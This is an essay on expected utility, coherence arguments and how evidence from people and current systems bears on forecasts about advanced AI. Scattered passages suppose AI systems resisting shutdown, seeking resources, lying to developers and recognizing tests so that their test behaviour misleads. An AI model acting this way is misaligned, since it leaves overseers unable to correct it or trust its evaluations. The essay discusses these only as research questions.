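# What observed agents can and cannot tell us about idealized rational agents

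## Idealized rational agents and the claims made about them

An idealized rational agent is a decision-maker that exists only as a mathematical model, with stipulated properties such as perfectly consistent preferences or unlimited computing power. Economists and philosophers use such agents to study choice. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, use them to reason about machines more capable than any that exist. An observed agent is a real decision-maker whose behaviour we can study, such as a person, an animal, a company or a trained AI system. Observed agents often fail to match idealized ones, and both critics and defenders of arguments about advanced AI cite observed agents as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the exact claim made about the idealized agent.

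The model behind most of these arguments is the expected utility maximizer. (AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward with unlimited computation, is a more elaborate relative.) An agent has a preference between two options when it ranks one as more choiceworthy than the other. Some options are lotteries, meaning that they yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Utilities are numbers that express how the agent values each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

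EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An expected utility maximizer always chooses an option for which this sum is highest.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker gives utility 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order, and it is not obvious where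 numbers for those gaps could come from.

An idealized agent's utilities can be derived from its preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. The traveller then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and the odds are adjusted until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The end points are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would serve as well as 0, 0.75 and 1. For the same reason, the numbers can't be compared across people. Two travellers can have identical utilities on this scale even if one longs for Cardiff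 and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

### The axioms and the theorem

This way of measuring assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to replace that assumption with conditions on preferences alone. X ≽ Y means that the agent considers X at least as good as Y, X ~ Y means that it is indifferent between them, and pX + (1 − p)Y is a lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. The standard version of these conditions now consists of four axioms.

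- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two lotteries. For all X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both).
- *Transitivity.* The agent's rankings carry over from one comparison to the next. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Continuity.* Some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as anything ranked between them. If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is a probability p such that pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y.
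- *Independence.* Mixing the same third option into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. For every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.

Each of these can be disputed. Someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or to reach the age of sixty, which would violate completeness. (If "preference" only means what one picks when forced to pick, completeness is hard to violate but has much less content.) Continuity looks false to anyone who thinks that no odds would justify risking death for $10, though the same person will probably cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 note. Independence has been the most disputed, for reasons illustrated by the Allais choices below.

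Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Preferences that satisfy the axioms have what we can call axiomatic coherence.

The traveller's case illustrates the proof. Continuity guarantees that every outcome, like Bangkok, has a matching lottery between the best outcome and the worst. If the traveller has an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, independence allows us to replace Bangkok with its matching lottery without affecting the traveller's ranking. This gives a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. Any lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and the agent prefers whichever lottery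 gives the higher chance of the best. That chance is also the lottery's expected utility. The argument also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem in 1954 for choices without stated probabilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine utilities and a unique set of probabilities, which one can read as the agent's beliefs.

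### Computing utilities and acting as if

Neither theorem describes what goes on inside the agent. On an explicit reading, an expected utility maximizer stores probabilities and utilities, calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the highest. On an as-if reading, its choices fit some utility function, however it arrived at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) makes the same distinction between a modest version of the theory, on which people can be described as maximizers, and a bolder one, on which this description fits because they really have beliefs and desires of the right strength that produce their choices. A walker who calculates expected utilities and a walker who grabs an umbrella out of habit whenever the sky is grey may behave identically for years.

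Observing more choices of the same sort cannot establish the explicit reading over the as-if one. Several philosophers make this objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility. If an agent's choices fit the hypothesis that it has orderly probabilities and maximizes expected utility, they also fit the hypothesis that its degrees of belief break the laws of probability and that it follows some other rule. The first description is usually neater, which is a reason to prefer it as a summary but a weaker reason to think it describes how the agent decides. The difference may not matter much for predicting choices close to those already seen, but it matters more in unfamiliar conditions, where the calculating walker would respond to a new forecast and the habitual one would not.

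The as-if reading can also become empty. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace discusses a point made by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Any behaviour, even that of a robot twitching on the floor, maximizes a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other. So saying that an agent acts as if it maximizes some utility function rules out nothing unless one restricts what the utilities can be about. If they can only be about money, say, or the state of the world next year, then behaviour could contradict the claim.

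### Three kinds of claim

"Rational agents maximize expected utility" can be a mathematical, normative or predictive claim. As a mathematical claim, it means that any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Only a mistake in the proof could overturn this result, and the proof is correct.

A normative claim concerns how one ought to choose. Anyone who makes such a claim has to defend the axioms as requirements of rationality, because the theorem does not show that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, which means choosing well given one's ends. The theory faces challenges over infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion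 to risk, and each challenge has prompted rival theories.

Predictive claims are about what agents of some kind will be like. Economists have long made them about consumers and investors. In alignment, the usual claim is that a capable future agent will be a maximizer, or close enough to one that the model gives good forecasts of its behaviour. A predictive claim needs evidence about the agents it covers, or a reason to think that whatever produces them will push them towards the model. The normative claim is not enough support by itself, since agents may not be as they ought to be.

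### The Allais choices

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that has different implications for each kind of claim. Both choices involve a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 11% chance of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
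| 10% chance of 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

People choose first between the sure 100 and the gamble, then between the 11% chance of 100 and the 10% chance of 500. Many take the sure 100 in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 in the second. Giving up a certain fortune feels reckless when there is even a small risk of ending up with nothing, but someone who will probably win nothing anyway may as well try for the larger prize.

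No utility function over the prizes fits that pair of choices. Set u(0) = 0 and u(500) = 1. Preferring the sure 100 to the gamble means that

u(100) > 0.10 + 0.89 × u(100), and so u(100) > 10/11.

Preferring the 10% chance of 500 to the 11% chance of 100 means that

0.10 > 0.11 × u(100), and so u(100) < 10/11.

The table shows where independence fails. Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under either option, so by independence they should not affect which option one prefers. Without that column, the two choices are identical.

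The pattern is common. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin 2019) reviews five experimental studies from 1968 to 1979, with between 19 and 72 subjects each. The share of people whose choices conflicted with expected utility ranged from 27% to 61%. The top figure comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who chose their amounts to bring out the effect. Carelessness does not explain the results well. If people were just making mistakes, we would expect a fair number of both kinds of inconsistency, but most violators take the sure 100 and then the 10% chance of 500, and few do the reverse.

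The theorem covers only agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and these people's preferences do not, so their choices don't refute it. The theorem also implies that no utility function over the same prizes will fit their choices, because any preferences that maximize expected utility satisfy all four axioms, and theirs violate independence.

The experiments bear on the normative claim only if we add a premise about whose choices carry authority. Allais's premise was that if people who are sensible by independent standards violate the independence axiom, that is evidence that rationality permits it. Mongin argues from the records of the 1952 Paris conference, where Allais confronted the defenders of expected utility, that Allais was concerned with the "rational man" and not the "real man". When Allais gave Savage choices that tested the axiom in Paris, Savage's own answers violated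 the theory. On reflection, Savage decided that he had made an error, much as if he had found a contradiction among his beliefs, and changed his preferences to match the axioms.

Savage's response suggests testing whether people give up the pattern once they understand what is wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on descriptive theory summarizes the results, which are not what Savage might have hoped for. Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) gave business executives arguments for and against the axioms. They tended to correct their violations of transitivity but were much less willing to change their Allais-type choices, and Paul Slovic and Tversky (1974) confirmed this reluctance. But van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) found significantly fewer violations when people saw how their choices turned out. Neither finding settles whether the norm is correct, because a preference that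 people keep could be reasonable or a deep-seated mistake, and deciding which requires an argument about rationality.

The universal predictive claim, that all agents maximize expected utility, is false, because there are many clear counterexamples. (Mongin points out that the assumption about lotteries over lotteries could be at fault instead of independence, but expected utility fails as a description either way.) One well-known defense is to redescribe the prizes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune brings regret, so perhaps the 0 under ticket 1 in the gamble is really "0 plus regret", which is worse than the other zeros. That change removes the contradiction. But the same move can rescue the theory from any violation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory warns. Redescription is surely right sometimes, since people do feel regret, but without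 limits on it the claim predicts nothing, as with the twitching robot.

Alignment arguments use a narrower predictive claim, which concerns only sufficiently capable agents, so experiments in which students choose between lotteries do not refute it. Its defenders typically argue that an agent without axiomatic coherence is open to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain, and that capable agents will not stay open to such losses. AI Impacts concludes that such arguments show some pressure on advanced AI towards coherence, though its strength is unknown and may be negligible, and do not show that advanced AI must be coherent. Much depends on whether it will be, including forecasts that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off.

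Nobody can observe the idealized agents these forecasts are about, only humans, animals, organizations and existing AI systems. Some of these may resemble future AI more than others do. What can we learn from them about the predictive claims that alignment arguments depend on?

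## When evidence about one agent carries over to another

Using observed agents to draw conclusions about advanced AI means transferring a finding from one kind of agent to another. Medical researchers do this when they test drugs on rats before giving them to people, and governments sometimes adopt a welfare programme nationwide because it worked in one city. Whether we should trust a transfer to future AI depends on the form of the claim, whether the two kinds of agent share the causes behind the finding, how behaviour changes as agents approach ideal rationality, and whether we would expect different evidence if the claim were false.

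### The form of the claim

A single observed agent, even an atypical one, can refute a claim about all agents, as with the Allais choices. It can also prove that something is possible. If a trained AI system lies to its developers in an experiment, then trained systems can lie to their developers.

Whether a claim about "most AI systems" is true can depend on whether it means most of those that companies will deploy or most that are mathematically possible. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Richard Ngo discussed a difference of this kind, between optimal policies and the policies that training finds. Existing systems are also a poor sample of future ones. A few companies built most of the systems that researchers study, using similar methods and overlapping data, so fifty of them may not provide much more evidence than five.

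No single case can refute the claim that sufficiently capable agents will be coherent, because a defender can always put the threshold higher. But a claim that no observation could count against is not much use as a forecast. It becomes testable if its defenders specify roughly how capable an agent has to be, or how quickly inconsistency should decline as agents become more capable. Trends are therefore better evidence than single cases, though they are not conclusive, because a trend can stop.

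### Shared causes

The simplest approach assumes that a finding carries over unless we know of a difference that would prevent it. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Trott notes that, oddly, this approach makes a transfer easier to justify when we know less about the two populations, because we are aware of fewer differences between them.

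Establishing that the same mechanism operates in both populations would be better, but this leads to a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) gives a schematic version. Suppose that X causes Y in the population we have studied, through an intermediate step Z. To be confident that X causes Y in the target population, we would like to know that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But if we knew that, we would already know that X causes Y in the target population and would not need to study the first one.

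Steel's solution is to compare only some stages of the mechanism, which he calls comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from moulds that caused cancer in rats but not in mice in experiments. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer than others, but they also had high rates of hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. It was therefore unclear whether humans were more like rats or mice, and a trial that fed people aflatoxins to find out would be unethical.

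The first phase of aflatoxin metabolism was similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat livers, the remaining poison attached to DNA, and cells with this damage had unusually many mutations of one kind. Aflatoxins caused the same kind of mutation in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore a better model for humans than the mouse. Reaching this conclusion required comparing the species only at points where a difference was likely and would matter, not tracing the whole process in humans. Late stages through which any effect has to pass are especially informative, because important earlier differences should show up there.

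This solution works better for identifying the cause of something that has already happened than for making predictions. When researchers compared the species, people had already eaten aflatoxins and some had developed cancer, so the question was whether the aflatoxins had caused the cancer. Khosrowi contrasts this with prediction, where neither the cause nor the effect has occurred yet in the target. Many features of a mechanism show up only in how agents respond once the cause is present. Khosrowi argues that the statistical data economists prefer can't establish that two populations are similar enough for prediction, and that economists may need qualitative evidence as well.

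Forecasts about advanced AI concern systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can inspect the late stages of their mechanisms. Researchers can compare the early stages, such as training methods and developers' incentives, and each new generation of systems lets them compare a little more. The comparison loses value if developers change their methods.

To apply the test, we have to identify the mechanism an argument relies on. In the money-pump argument, roughly, an inconsistent agent loses something it needs, and then training, competition or the agent's own reflection removes the inconsistency. When a student in a laboratory makes the inconsistent choices that Allais described, nobody exploits them afterwards, so the student is weak evidence about agents under that pressure. A trading firm that loses money whenever its trades are inconsistent is better evidence, whether or not it becomes more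 consistent. For the analogy between evolution and AI training, the test is whether natural selection and training shape goals in a similar way.

A shared cause can also work differently in each population. In one of Khosrowi's examples, supplementary teaching makes schooling more beneficial where it helps students review material, but less beneficial where peers stigmatize students for needing help. Similarly, competition might put inconsistent agents at a disadvantage where rivals have time to exploit the inconsistency, but favor fast, sloppy decisions where they don't.

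Causes may also change as agents become more capable. Steel borrows an example from the anthropologist James Scott, about an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, rich and poor villagers both benefited. But two crops required quick harvests, so landowners began renting combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers, who then earned less. A forecast based on the first few seasons would have been wrong, even if the data were accurate. Similarly, an AI system could learn to recognize tests, and its behaviour in them would then no longer be a reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

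### Behaviour near the limit

Even if the right pressures exist and agents do become more and more rational, it doesn't follow that they will behave more and more like the perfectly rational agent.

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, explains why, using examples from geometry and physics. An approximation is an inexact description of a system. An idealization is a different system, real or imaginary, with properties that inexactly describe the first one. Take a body of unit mass that falls from rest through thin air, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a small coefficient of friction. Its speed at time t is

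v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, v = gt is a good approximation. It is also exactly true of a body falling in a vacuum, so the vacuum case is a good idealization. (A system can be a good idealization for one purpose and a bad one for another. A clay brick is a fine stand-in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not if we want to know whether it floats.)

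Some approximations do not correspond to any such system. Norton lengthens a sphere of radius 1 in two ways. One is to insert a cylinder of length a between the two halves, which produces a capsule with surface area 2πa + 4π and volume πa + 4π/3. As a grows, the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has this ratio, so it is a good idealization of a long capsule.

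Stretching the whole sphere in one direction produces an ellipsoid instead. If its half-length a is large, its volume is 4πa/3 and its surface area is close to π²a, so the ratio approaches

π²a ÷ (4πa/3) = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36.

In the limit, these ellipsoids also become an infinite cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio of surface area to volume is still 2. But however long an ellipsoid gets, its ratio never falls below 2.35. An ellipsoid tapers along its entire length, unlike an infinite cylinder, so its average radius is always π/4 of its greatest radius. So 3π/4 is a good approximation of the ratio for very long ellipsoids, but the infinite cylinder is a bad idealization of them. In a similar case from physics, an infinite chain of masses and springs can start moving spontaneously, violating conservation of energy, although no finite chain can.

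Perfectly rational agents could be misleading in the same way. An agent with unlimited computing power makes no errors of calculation, but agents with more and more computing power don't necessarily make fewer errors, because they may take on harder problems as their power grows. Such an agent could keep doubling its computing power and still get 5% of its problems wrong. The hard problems would grow along with the agent, as the tapering ends grow with the ellipsoid, so the limit of its error rate would be 5%, while the unlimited agent's rate is zero. Other properties may approach the values they have in the unlimited agent. Anyone who argues from an idealized agent therefore needs a reason to think that the property they rely on is more like the capsule's ratio than the ellipsoid's.

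### Partial improvements

Agents that can't reach an ideal may not benefit from getting closer to it. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best, which concerns what to do when some of the conditions for an optimum can't be met. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, describes the result as purely negative, in that the conditions for maximizing a function don't tell us how to improve it piecemeal if we can't satisfy them all. In a standard model of a perfectly competitive economy, for example, every price equals the cost of producing one more unit. If some prices can't equal that cost, setting just one of the others equal to its cost may raise or lower welfare.

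Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, shows that the mathematics of the theory of second best applies well beyond economics. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, illustrates it with amounts of apples (a), bananas (b) and cherries (c). Welfare is ab + bc + ca, and the amounts must satisfy a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1. The highest possible welfare is about 1.218, with a = 0.577 and b = c = 0.668. If a further constraint rules out the ideal trade-off between apples and cherries, the best remaining option has a = 0.328, b = 0.626 and c = 0.946, with welfare of about 1.108. Keeping bananas and cherries equal under this constraint, as they are in the ideal case, would reduce welfare to about 1.097.

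An agent's faults can offset each other. An investor who overestimates every opportunity may still do reasonably well if they are also excessively afraid of losses. Correcting only the fear could make the investor much poorer, even though it would make them more rational in one respect.

Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theorem of the second best concerns only ratios between quantities that interact and trade off against each other. If the things we value contribute separately, and more of each is always better, the best achievable state is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. So the theorem gives us a reason to check whether the components of rationality interact, but not a general reason to avoid approaching the ideal.

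The philosopher Julia Staffel (2018) argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Suppose that someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. We can measure inaccuracy by adding the squared distances from the truth, which gives 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Moving to the nearest coherent beliefs, 50% each, reduces this to 0.50 in either case. Moving to 90% and 10% would also make the beliefs coherent, but their inaccuracy would be 0.02 if it rains and 1.62 if it doesn't. So only some ways of becoming more coherent are sure to improve accuracy.

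Learning can change which of two agents is closer to coherence. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic describes two incoherent agents who toss a coin and update their beliefs about its bias by Bayes' rule. One result of the toss leaves the same agent closer to coherence, and the other reverses the order. Babic objects that a judgement about who is more rational shouldn't depend on luck. Part of the difficulty is that it isn't obvious how incoherent agents should learn, because the standard updating rule is not defined for incoherent beliefs, as De Bona and Staffel point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021). Staffel (2017) shows in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* that non-ideal agents who form new beliefs by the ideal rules don't always get the best results, so they shouldn't always use those rules.

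A possible conflict between coherence and performance matters more for forecasts about AI. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, a summary of his own research written for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, David Thorstad proposes that in many situations, beyond a certain point, changes that make judgements more accurate also tend to make them less coherent. Developers train AI systems mainly to perform well, so if Thorstad is right, training could leave some incoherence in place or even add to it.

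### Discriminating evidence

An observation supports a claim only to the extent that we would have been less likely to make it if the claim were false. Suppose we find that today's agents are inconsistent and want to know whether later agents will be coherent. Early systems would probably be inconsistent in any case. Say that the probability of finding inconsistency today is 0.95 if later agents will be coherent and 0.99 if they won't. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply our prior odds that later agents will be coherent by the ratio of these probabilities, known as the likelihood ratio:

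new odds = prior odds × (0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ prior odds × 0.96

Someone who started at 50% should now be at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%. Consistency would have been far more informative, because its likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5 would have raised 50% to 83%.

Repeating the experiment on similar models may add little evidence. Ten independent findings of this kind would have a combined ratio of about 0.66 and would lower the probability from 50% to 40%. But experiments on similar models are not independent, because once the first has found inconsistency, we should expect the others to find it too. All ten together may therefore leave the probability close to 49%.

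A trend could be stronger evidence. Suppose the probability that inconsistency declines from one generation of systems to the next is 0.8 if later agents will be coherent, and 0.4 otherwise. Then observing a decline doubles the odds that later agents will be coherent, raising a probability of 50% to 67%. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but choosing them forces us to consider how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter use the same Bayesian framework to analyse confirmation by analogy for hypotheses that nobody can confirm directly.

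This test applies to defenders of alignment arguments as much as to their critics. If researchers instruct a model to pursue a goal at all costs and it does so, its behavior is weak evidence that future systems will pursue goals ruthlessly without such instructions, because any model that follows instructions well might have done the same.

### The case for and against idealized models

*Infinite Idealizations in Science*, by Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, lists perfectly rational agents alongside point masses as examples of the idealized models scientists often use. Astronomers can treat planets as points and still predict their orbits well, because a planet's size has very little effect on its path. A model of a perfectly rational agent might succeed for a similar reason. It includes the agent's goal and the options for achieving it, but leaves out how the agent works, which is what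 we know least about in the case of future AI. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win, and the stronger the champion, the safer the prediction. Forecasters who rely only on observed agents have to assume that future agents will have the same limitations, and this assumption gets riskier the faster AI improves.

However, physicists can trust their idealizations because they know more than the idealizations contain. They have the full equation for the falling body, so they can calculate that ignoring the air causes an error of about gkt²/2. Nobody has an equation for real agents in which some coefficient of irrationality shrinks to zero, so we can't calculate how wrong the idealized model is, or be sure that it gets less wrong as agents improve. Lipsey similarly objects that real economies violate the conditions for an optimum almost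 everywhere, and that nobody has built a general model that includes these violations. He therefore considers using the ideal conditions to guide policy closer to an act of faith than a judgement. The chess comparison also favors the idealized model, since a chess player has one clear goal and the rules don't change.

The objection is strongest where a forecast depends on the agent being perfect. The model has no error term, so the best substitute is to relax its assumptions a little and check whether the conclusion still holds. Some conclusions probably do. For example, people who make Allais's choices still find money useful, and they earn and save it. Other conclusions are less likely to hold. A perfectly coherent agent can't be money-pumped, but an agent that is consistent 99% of the time might lose a great deal if someone looks for the other 1% and exploits it.

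## What human choices show about utility maximization

People are the observed agents we know best, but to judge from their choices whether they maximize utility, we first have to decide which choices would count as failing to. A trader who owns an apple might pay a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The trader then has an apple again but is three pennies poorer. No utility function over apples, bananas and carrots fits these trades, because it would have to rank the banana above the apple, the carrot above the banana, and the apple above the carrot.

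Now suppose an outcome includes when the trader has the food. Perhaps the trader prefers a banana at noon to an apple at noon, a carrot at one o'clock to a banana at one, and an apple at two to a carrot at two. These preferences do not form a circle, and each trade was worth the penny to the trader. If we describe outcomes finely enough, we can find non-circular preferences that fit any behaviour.

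Sometimes the finer description is the right one. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in a basket but would take an apple if there were two. If we describe the options only as an apple or nothing, the guest's preference reverses. But taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not, so the guest's preferences are consistent once we include manners. We can't tell from the choices alone that the guest's options should be described more finely and the fruit trader's shouldn't.

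The twitching robot is the extreme case, since the utility function that fits it doesn't help us predict what it will do next. One reply is that some utility functions are more useful than others. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a response to Rohin Shah's post on this problem, a system is goal-directed if modelling it as an expected utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. We could predict the robot with a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the action with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate. We can usually predict a chess program more easily by asking what we would do if we wanted to win than by working through its code by hand. A commenter objected that many people without technical knowledge also predict their laptops best by treating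 them as having goals, yet nobody should fear that laptops will take over. The most efficient way to predict a system therefore depends partly on who is predicting it.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues instead that we should look inside the agent. In one of her examples, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the assistant's choices come from a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and it weighs these differently each time, then it is inconsistent by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though we could also describe it as wanting exactly this sequence. With people, we can at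 least ask whether a trader fancied a carrot at one o'clock or is dismayed to find three pennies missing.

Economists usually deal with the problem by restricting what can count as an outcome. They assume that people care only about amounts of goods or money, that tastes stay the same throughout the test, and that more is better. The last assumption matters because someone who is indifferent between all outcomes maximizes utility whatever they choose. A failed test therefore means that the person is inconsistent or that one of the assumptions is wrong.

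### Testing consistency with prices

Revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson pioneered in the 1930s, starts from the idea that people who buy one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another show that they like the first at least as much. Let pᵢ be the prices on occasion i and xᵢ the bundle bought, so that pᵢ·xᵢ is its cost. Then xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ. If a chain of such comparisons leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, is the condition that

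if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then pⱼ·xᵢ ≥ pⱼ·xⱼ.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a shopper's choices rank xᵢ at least as high as xⱼ, then xᵢ must have cost at least as much as xⱼ when the shopper bought xⱼ. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the purchases fit some continuous utility function that always increases with more goods. Researchers can therefore test for utility maximization without guessing the shopper's tastes.

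Suppose a shopper buys rice and beans on two days, and the pairs of numbers below give rice first.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

On each day, the shopper turned down the other bundle even though it was cheaper. The shopper therefore strictly prefers each bundle to the other, which no utility function of the permitted kind can fit. The shopper also wasted money, since buying the bundles in the opposite order would have provided the same six units of rice and six of beans for 16 instead of 20.

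GARP doesn't measure how serious a violation is. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index does this by shrinking every budget to a fraction e of its size and counting a bundle as rejected only if it would have fitted within the smaller budget. The index is the largest e at which the conflict disappears. In this case the smaller budget is 10e, and the choices conflict as long as 10e is greater than 8. At e = 0.8 the shopper could be indifferent between the bundles, so the index is 0.8. Consistent choices have an index of 1.

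*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several alternatives. The money pump index measures how much a trader could extract from our shopper. A trader who bought each bundle on the day it cost 8 and sold it to the shopper for 10 would make 4 on sales of 20, for an index of 0.2. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another, here one out of two. The minimum cost index is the lowest cost of removing the conflict by ignoring some of the revealed preferences. Ignoring either one here costs 2 out of 20, or 0.1.

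A high score means little if the test was easy. If a shopper could afford much more of everything in June than in May, their choices in the two months might be unable to conflict. Researchers therefore compare people's scores with those of simulated shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets.

### How consistent people are

In the best-known large test, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices online. In each choice, they divided points between two accounts, which were equally likely to be the one that paid out. The rate at which they could trade points in one account for points in the other varied from choice to choice. The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical participant's violations. On average, older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than young ones,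 and people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those with high incomes.

More consistent people also tended to be richer. In a sample of 517 households, an increase of one standard deviation in the consistency score of the person who managed the finances was associated with 18% more household wealth, and other versions of the estimate ranged from 15% to 19%. Choi and colleagues compared households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, and adding income from earlier years barely changed the result. The evidence was weaker when they analysed wealth in euros instead of its logarithm (p = 0.054). They interpret the link as a sign that a general decision-making ability affects wealth. That is plausible, but the data can't rule out that some other trait, such as patience with fiddly tasks, helps people both in online experiments and with their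 savings.

If such a general ability exists, people who are consistent in experiments should be consistent elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers made 22 choices between risky allocations, similar to the Dutch ones, and the researchers also had 24 months of data on the customers' meat and vegetable purchases. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But across people the two scores were uncorrelated on all four indices the researchers used.

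Although the average scores were similar, the results differed widely on a second test. For each customer, the researchers kept the monthly budgets but shuffled how the customer had split the money between meat and vegetables, 10,000 times. They counted someone as an approximate utility maximizer if fewer than 5% of these shuffled versions scored higher than the real one. In the experiment 77% of people passed, but in the supermarket only 23% did. Someone who spends roughly the same share on meat every month, with some random variation, can evidently get a high score without responding consistently to prices. Supermarket shopping may also be a less fair test. To apply GARP, the researchers had to assume that tastes for meat and vegetables stay the same for two years and do not depend on what else people buy, so a family could fail just because it eats more stew in winter.

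Noisy scores could also hide a correlation. Nitsch and three colleagues (2022) examined eight datasets with over 1,600 participants and found that measures of individual rationality had low reliability, meaning that they don't consistently distinguish between people when measurements are repeated. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, the correlation between people's efficiency indices in two parts of one experiment was −0.033. The correlation was no better for the money pump index, but it reached 0.303 for the Houtman–Maks index and 0.353 for the minimum cost index. One likely reason for the efficiency index's low reliability is that it depends only on a person's worst violation, so one mistake can greatly lower an otherwise good score.

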